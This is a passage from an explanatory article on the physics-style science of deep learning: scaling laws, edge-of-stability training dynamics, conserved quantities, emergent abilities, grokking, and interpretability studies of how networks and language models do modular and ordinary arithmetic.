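where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. What makes the problem hard is that billions of weights affect one another, and physicists have long experience with systems of many interacting parts.

The theory has already given engineers a practical way to tune wide networks. In the first infinite-width limit that theorists studied, a network's weights hardly moved during training and its hidden features stayed as random as they had been at the start. In a different limit, the weights of the final layer shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, so the other weights have to move further to compensate, and the network learns features. The same analysis shows how to adjust the step size as networks get wider, so engineers can tune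 it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one, where tuning would take more compute. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use in practice.

They also point to results that recur across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If the details of the architecture matter so little, a simple explanation may exist. But this evidence is weaker for internal representations than for outputs, because how similar two networks' representations appear depends heavily on the measure used.

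### What a tenfold increase buys

The best-known regularity is the scaling law. Jared Kaplan and colleagues made it famous for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and a common form is

$$L = L_\infty + A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the number of weights, the amount of training data or the computing power. $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss approaches as $x$ increases, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss approaches that floor.

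In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with separate terms for size and data to more than 400 language models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They got

$$L = 1.8172 + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478} + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Multiplying $N$ by ten multiplies the second term by $10^{-0.3478}$, or about 0.45. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes 55% of the loss that comes from the model being too small. With the data fixed at 200 billion tokens, the formula gives:

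| Weights | Loss due to limited size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 2.04 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by only about 8%, because most of the loss comes from the floor. The typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 9.8% to 11.9%. The second increase helps less than half as much, and this estimate extrapolates beyond the models in the fit, which had up to about 16 billion weights.

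The general pattern has held up better than the numbers. Hoffmann's team published a fit that implied training on about 70 tokens per weight, although they trained their own 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens per weight. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the conflict to rounding and an optimiser that stopped too early. Their corrected formula implies about 20, in agreement with the original team's two other methods. The original error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken around 600,000 training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the main results hold under three ways of counting the models' weights.

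Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. All five were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a scaling law as a local empirical model, because its exponents can change with experimental conditions.

### Where the exponents come from

A physicist would want to calculate the exponent 0.3478 before training any models, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably across realistic settings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular suggestion that the power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank.

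Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose superposition as another source of neural scaling laws. They modified the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features were more common than others, and used a training setting to control how many features the model stored.

With little superposition, a model with $m$ hidden dimensions stores roughly the $m$ most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1, the loss falls as $m^{-(a-1)}$. The loss follows a power law only because the frequencies do, and the exponent depends on the data.

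With strong superposition, the model stores every feature and most of the loss comes from interference. Two directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as $1/m$. Liu and colleagues found an exponent of 1 for many frequency distributions, although very uneven frequencies produced a larger exponent.

They then looked at four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The overlaps between the tokens' output directions shrank roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. To compare this with Hoffmann's models, they estimated that the number of weights grows as $m^{2.52}$. This converts an exponent of about 0.35 for the number of weights to 0.88 for width, which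 is also close to 1.

The match is suggestive, but superposition isn't the only possible explanation. Liu and colleagues mention a rival model in which loss is also proportional to $1/m$, because wider networks average out more noise. They think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. Their own theory covers how a model represents tokens, and they only assume that the loss from its remaining calculations shrinks at a similar rate as models grow. They did not study scaling with data or explain why language models have strong superposition.

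*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to predicting an exponent in advance, for models limited only by their amount of training data. The argument starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Correlations between tokens $n$ places apart weaken roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the model can detect a correlation only up to the distance where the correlation equals the noise, $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$.

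A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^*$ into this expression gives a loss above the floor proportional to

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

If $\beta = 1$, a hundredfold increase in data lets the model use text from ten times further back. If $\gamma$ is also 0.325, the value Cagnetta and colleagues measured for a collection of simple children's stories, the same increase cuts the loss above the floor by a little more than half.

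The predicted exponents matched those of small transformers trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles, with no constants adjusted to fit the scaling curves. But the prediction didn't come from the text alone. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so the team estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. The argument also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which the team expects to fail for shallow networks. They tested only two collections of text. They cite experiments by Barkeshli and others in which networks followed power laws on artificial data that had no obvious power law, so statistics like these may not be the only source of power-law scaling.

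### The edge of stability

A second regularity concerns the steps that training takes. Take a single weight $w$ and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $a$ is the curvature, meaning how steeply the sides of the valley bend upwards. The gradient is $aw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta a w_t = (1 - \eta a)\,w_t$$

Each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means $a < 2/\eta$. At a step size of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. With a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps across the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

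A network has many weights, so its loss has a different curvature in each direction. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness usually rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods, contrary to the obvious expectation that successful training keeps the sharpness safely below $2/\eta$.

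In one run with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training then recovered. In another run, the team waited until the sharpness had settled at 200, then cut the step size to raise the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again, which is good evidence that the step size had been holding it down.

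Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillations don't grow forever. A real loss isn't exactly quadratic, and its sharpness $S$ changes from place to place. If the weights are a distance $x$ from the middle of the valley, along the sharpest direction $u$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L + xSu + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

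with every quantity measured at the middle. As the weights jump from side to side, $x$ alternates between positive and negative and the second term averages out. The third term doesn't, because $x^2$ is always positive. It pushes the weights towards places with lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the oscillations grow. The team used this idea to derive equations for the smoothed path of training, which predicted the loss curves of several practical networks accurately. Nobody has a full explanation of why the sharpness tends to rise in the first place.

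These results apply to training that uses the whole dataset at every step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, and the sharpness then usually settles below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient and found that its average over batches settles at $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for why the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

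Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the effect in language models with up to 787 million weights. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and tested which step sizes made training on it diverge. The actual step size was often close to the critical one. But the effect disappeared when the batches were small enough or the step size had fallen far enough, as it normally does late in training. They also had to correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards. There the factor $1 - \eta a$ is greater than 1 for any positive step size, so training on the approximation diverges even though the real training run does not.

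Newer training methods complicate the law further. One is Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues trained a small image network with Muon and found that the optimiser-adjusted sharpness rose well past the expected threshold without training failing (*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, 2026). Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied a version of Muon without momentum in language models of up to 1 billion weights (*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, 2026). They found that a generalised sharpness levelled off but did not determine how the updates were aligned.

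Researchers have thus had to redefine the stable quantity several times. This could be normal progress, since the first version of a physical law often covers only a special case. But it could also make the law too easy to defend against contrary evidence, because one of the many possible measures of curvature may level off by chance. Interventions like the change of step size are more convincing than another curve that levels off.

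### Conserved quantities

In physics, a symmetry often implies that some quantity stays constant. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws of motion are the same everywhere in space. Networks have symmetries too, since many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs.

The simplest case is a network with two weights in a row, whose output is $abx$ for an input $x$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. The loss therefore depends only on the product $ab$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, and training takes infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

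$$\frac{da}{dt} = -gb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -ga$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -2gab + 2gab = 0$$

so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Suppose the weights start at 2 and 1 and the data require a product of 6. Infinitely many pairs have that product, but only one positive pair also has $a^2 - b^2 = 3$, so training must end at about 2.77 and 2.16. If both weights had started at 1, they would both have ended at about 2.45.

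Simon and colleagues list similar laws for larger networks. In a deep linear network, the matrix $W_\ell W_\ell^{\top} - W_{\ell+1}^{\top}W_{\ell+1}$ is conserved for each pair of neighbouring layers. ReLU neurons have the same symmetry as the two-weight example, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. Rotations inside an attention head give another conserved quantity.

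Real training takes steps of finite size, which break these laws slightly. In the two-weight network, one step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2 g^2$. If $\eta g$ is 0.1, $a^2 - b^2$ shrinks by 1% in that step. These changes are predictable but can add up over a long run.

### What these laws leave out

The derivation of $a^2 - b^2$ doesn't use the data, so the quantity would stay constant whether the network learned to recognise tumours or traffic lights. Measuring it therefore doesn't show which of these the network learned.

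A law for the loss has a similar limitation. Dravid and colleagues point out that such laws reveal little about how a model organises its representations, so they counted shared neurons and fitted a power law to the counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss could differ in reasoning ability if they differ in superposition.

The average loss can also hide large changes. If a skill matters for one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, acquiring it lowers the average loss by 0.002. That is about 1% of the gain from growing from 1 billion to 10 billion weights in the table above, so a researcher watching only the average would almost certainly miss it.

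The case for learning mechanics is also subject to a selection effect. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the famous laws are exceptions among large-scale statistics, so a newcomer who picks a new quantity to measure shouldn't expect it to follow a simple formula.

### Are sudden abilities phase transitions?

Water that cools steadily turns to ice at a particular temperature. Physicists call such an abrupt change in a large-scale property a phase transition. The idea appealed to people who saw language models suddenly gain abilities as they grew, and some toy models of superposition did have sharp boundaries of this kind.

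In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, but still larger models did much better. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the answer is correct with probability $p^{10}$.

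| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. The team also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable score.

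This undermines the claim that something inside the model must have changed abruptly. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit. A smooth score helps with forecasting only if researchers know in advance which score to use.

Later work found that the choice of metric doesn't explain everything. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when they used a continuous score. Schaeffer and others reported the same year that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered. That probability can change with scale in ways the overall loss doesn't reflect.

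Some abrupt changes during training also have an identifiable cause inside the network. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Small transformers formed these heads during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner, which a choice of metric would not explain.

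Even so, a sudden change doesn't require anything discontinuous. In the two-weight network, suppose both weights start equal and very small, and the data require a product of $s$. With a squared-error loss and suitably scaled inputs, the product $z = ab$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2z(s - z)$$

While $z$ is tiny, it grows slowly. If $s$ is 1 and $z$ starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and then only 2.2 more to reach 90%. A second component with $s = 0.5$ and the same starting value takes 10.9 units to reach 10%, by which time the first has almost finished. Simon and colleagues describe this pattern in deep linear networks, which learn the strongest components of a task first. The loss curve has steps, even though the equation behind it is smooth. Grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised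 its training examples, is another reason to look inside a network before calling a jump a phase transition.

Sudden skills are also compatible with a smooth scaling law. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they are useful, and that this frequency of use follows a power law. Each skill may appear abruptly, but thousands of small drops in loss at different times add up to a smooth curve. If they are right, a company could accurately forecast the average loss of its next model and still not know which new skills the model would have.

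## Are the algorithms inside networks simple?

A model whose error follows a short formula could still produce its answers from a long list of special cases. To find out whether it does, researchers need a task with a known short procedure, and they often choose arithmetic.

### Grokking and modular addition

The result that raised hopes came from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, so 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 6 comes after 5.

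The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the finished network does. It places each number on a circle and represents it by the cosine and sine of its angle. The first number, $a$, sits at the angle $\alpha = 2\pi ka/113$ and the second, $b$, at $\beta = 2\pi kb/113$, where $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs according to the school formula

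$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. Adding angles takes care of the wrapping. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), turning 55 steps and then 71 more ends at the same point as 13, the correct answer, so the network never has to divide by 113.

The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$, on several circles at once. Leaving out the weight given to each circle, the score for modulus $p$ is

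$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, the scores are:

| Answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With all three circles, it scores 3.5 higher than every wrong answer, because an answer that is close on one circle is far away on another. With modulus 113, a single circle would give a margin of only 0.0015. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

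Nanda and colleagues tested the written algorithm and found that a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the simplified version was more accurate than the network it described.

Knowing the algorithm also let the team reconstruct how the network had learned it. They measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five final frequencies, and then without them. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes. The circular mechanism then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

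Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the circular solution needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Vikrant Varma and others in which the two solutions compete. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples.

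The abrupt change in accuracy thus had a gradual cause. But the team could measure that cause only once they knew the final frequencies, so the method could not have predicted when accuracy would jump.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks with the same accuracy worked differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention. Networks with ordinary attention appeared to add angles, which the team called the Clock algorithm. When the team replaced attention with a fixed average, the network used another method, called Pizza.

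A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The Clock algorithm, by contrast, has to multiply one input by the other.

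The midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and this weakens the signal. The score from one circle becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

With modulus 7 and $k = 1$, the extra factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer. The correct answer's lead over the next-highest answer falls from 0.34 to 0.08. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ, so a single circle cannot distinguish the two sums. Using several circles largely solves this. One Pizza network got 33% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle and 91% when they left it with three.

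The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's outputs on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. As the team gradually increased the amount of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more attention to switch.

Most of the networks fitted neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for future work. Their criterion for a clean circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have arranged the numbers in near-circles.

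Researchers also disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's values just before the nonlinear function. Among the networks they studied were one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong's team. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance and showed the same filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces a disc, while a pure Clock would have put every point on the rim. They also proved that the pure Clock shape cannot occur at this stage if each neuron adds one wave from $a$ to one from $b$ and treats the two inputs alike. Hundreds of trained networks came close to meeting these conditions.

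McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks approximate a single procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 34 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

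However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks for modulus 31 that are clear Clocks by one of Zhong's measures, which tests whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Every network scored above 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.6 indicate a Pizza. This is compatible with the disc, which was found in the first layer, because later steps can remove the dependence on distance before the output. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail an algorithm includes.

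### Two readings of group multiplication

A dispute over a related task shows how hard it is to identify an algorithm even in a tiny network. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing two in a row always has the same result as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group and the combining step multiplication. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict that single shuffle from the original two.

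They proposed that the networks generalise the trick from modular addition. Each shuffle $a$ has a matrix $\rho(a)$, the network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and it scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and tr means adding up the entries on the matrix's diagonal. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has a diagonal sum of $2\cos\theta$, so the formula gives the same cosine score as before, apart from a factor of two. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variance in the outputs of modular addition networks, but only 59% in one network trained on shuffles of five objects.

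Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for shuffles and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They concluded that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all shuffles that put object 1 in position 5. In their example, each of the two inputs contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to a neuron, and the contributions cancel exactly when the combined shuffle belongs to the set. An active neuron therefore rules out that placement. With five objects and five positions, 25 such facts are enough to identify any shuffle.

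The strongest evidence for this account comes from interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, because the two contributions still cancelled. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the contributions cancel. A ReLU is also zero when their sum is negative. After the replacement, the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

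Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets produces outputs that correlate with the matrix formula. Most of the original evidence therefore fits both accounts, even though both teams could examine every weight and every possible input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later tried to unify the explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Both proposals are short, so the dispute doesn't refute the idea that the networks use a short procedure. But showing that a neat formula fits a network's outputs well isn't enough to show that the network computes the formula.

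### How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion weights answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the middle and late MLP layers produced the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high accuracy.

Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others responded when, for example, one of the numbers was even. Each rule slightly raises the scores of many possible answers. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues called this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics" and assigned 91% of the important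 neurons to at least one type of rule.

The rules also predicted which neurons mattered for which sums. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Removing the neurons whose rules matched a particular sum hurt performance far more than removing the same number of other important neurons. The model's mistakes came from matching neurons giving the right answer less support in total, even though slightly more neurons matched the sums it got wrong than the sums it got right.

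Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, uses two paths to add numbers. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other looks up its last digit from the last digits of the inputs. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a value close to 92 and the second gives a final digit of 5, which together are enough to determine the answer, 95. This procedure is short, but it differs from the one taught in schools, which is to add the units first and carry.

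Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead found something close to the Clock algorithm when GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B added numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents a number roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and takes only nine values to describe. To test this description, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the representation of the right one. The model's own representation raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the fitted helix and 6.13 for the best general-purpose summary with nine values.

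In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from that helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation, which is the central step, and they note that Nanda's team could not either.

### Do these accounts conflict?

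The same neuron can appear in more than one of these accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would list a neuron that is active for even sums as a heuristic about even results, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of the circle with period 2. Similarly, a rule for results ending in 8 fits the circle with period 10, and the two paths in Claude resemble the helix's straight line and its period-10 circle. These accounts may therefore partly describe one mechanism at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features contribute to addition, but think they explain only part of it.

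The accounts disagree about whether the parts of the algorithm must be coordinated. In a bag of heuristics, each rule adds its support independently, and the rules aren't guaranteed to cover every case. A trigonometric method requires the neurons for one circle to be coordinated so that their combined output points to the right angle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found coordination of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to the plane of its own circle, and the arrows in a group sum to one that points at the answer for that period. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on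 sums of large numbers.

These 28 neurons aren't directly comparable with the thousands in Nikankin's circuits, because Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact. Some of their evidence fits both accounts. Removing the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which are odd when the answer is even. A trigonometric method would fail this way if it lost its smallest circle, and so would a bag of heuristics that lost its rules about odd and even results. The coordinated arrows are better evidence for a structured method, but they come from a single model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

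The addition circuit serves several tasks, but the model doesn't use its results reliably. For questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, it often computed the right sum internally, here 30, and then named the wrong month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) therefore goes somewhat too far in taking the circuit's 28 neurons as evidence of a general algorithm that supports trusting the model on additions nobody has tested, since a correct answer also depends on the steps after the addition.

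### Does more training or a larger model tidy things up?

In grokking, further training replaces a messy solution with a simple one. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in Pythia 6.9B, using copies of the model that its developers had saved during training. The copies ran from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. They found no other mechanism that the heuristics had replaced or that was replacing them. The final set of heuristics formed gradually as the model got better at arithmetic, and neurons already following their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed at each stage.

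The evidence on size is just as mixed. In Zhong's experiments, deeper networks were less likely to form clean circles. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing the heuristics that matched a sum had a similar effect in models with 8 and 70 billion weights, so they saw no sign that the larger model relied on them less. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of additions right, than in GPT-J, which got 80.5%. But Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this reflects a difference in the design of the MLP blocks. They also expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Isolating the effect of size would require models with the same design and training data, but the models in most of these comparisons differ in several ways.

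"Grokking Can Be Steered" treats the weight-update rule as a way to select which solution a network learns. How simple an algorithm is may therefore depend on how developers train a model, as well as on training time and model size.

### When the task supplies the answer

Nanda's network had few alternatives to representing numbers on a circle. In modular addition, numbers differ only in their place on a cycle, and any pattern on a cycle of 113 points is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, so finding waves in the weights is unsurprising. The informative results are that the network needed only five frequencies and that removing the others did no harm.

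*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. A standard theory of trained classifiers predicts a very different arrangement, with one fewer dimension than there are possible answers. The task evidently influences the result strongly, so seven studies of the same task are weaker evidence than they might seem.

Researchers also select the networks they study. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked, because these often have clean circuits that are easier to interpret. Zhong's main comparison of Clock and Pizza left out every network without clean circles. These choices are sensible for someone who wants to understand a circuit in detail. But if a researcher picks a task with a short exact solution, penalises large weights, trains until the network makes no mistakes and sets aside the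 untidy cases, the remaining networks will probably have learned a simple algorithm. The result is then little evidence of how often networks learn simple algorithms in general. Stander and colleagues attribute much of the success of such projects to the model having formed a distinct circuit that reflects the true structure of the task.

Researchers who study language models also make choices like these, which can favour either answer. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by hand after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a circle with period 100 partly because people count in tens.

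A fairer test is to check a prediction from the toy task in a model that wasn't trained for that task. Feucht and colleagues did this with questions such as which month is six months after August. Language models represent months on a circle, so the work on modular addition suggested that Llama would add on a circle of 12. Instead, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 neurons as for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state into a plain addition prompt, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. A likely reason is that Llama had already learned ordinary addition from its training text, whereas the toy networks had seen only modular sums.

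## Did a background in neuroscience or physics help or mislead?

Few researchers who moved from neuroscience or physics into interpretability have published accounts of what they had to unlearn, and no study seems to have measured whether such a background helped or hurt interpretability work. The evidence is a handful of personal remarks, some competing arguments about the field's history, and the cases themselves.

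### What researchers say about their own training

Olah expected little from neuroscience but came to take it more seriously, so his account is about learning from the field rather than discarding assumptions he got from it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expected living systems to be hopelessly messy when he went into biology research, but found them far more orderly.

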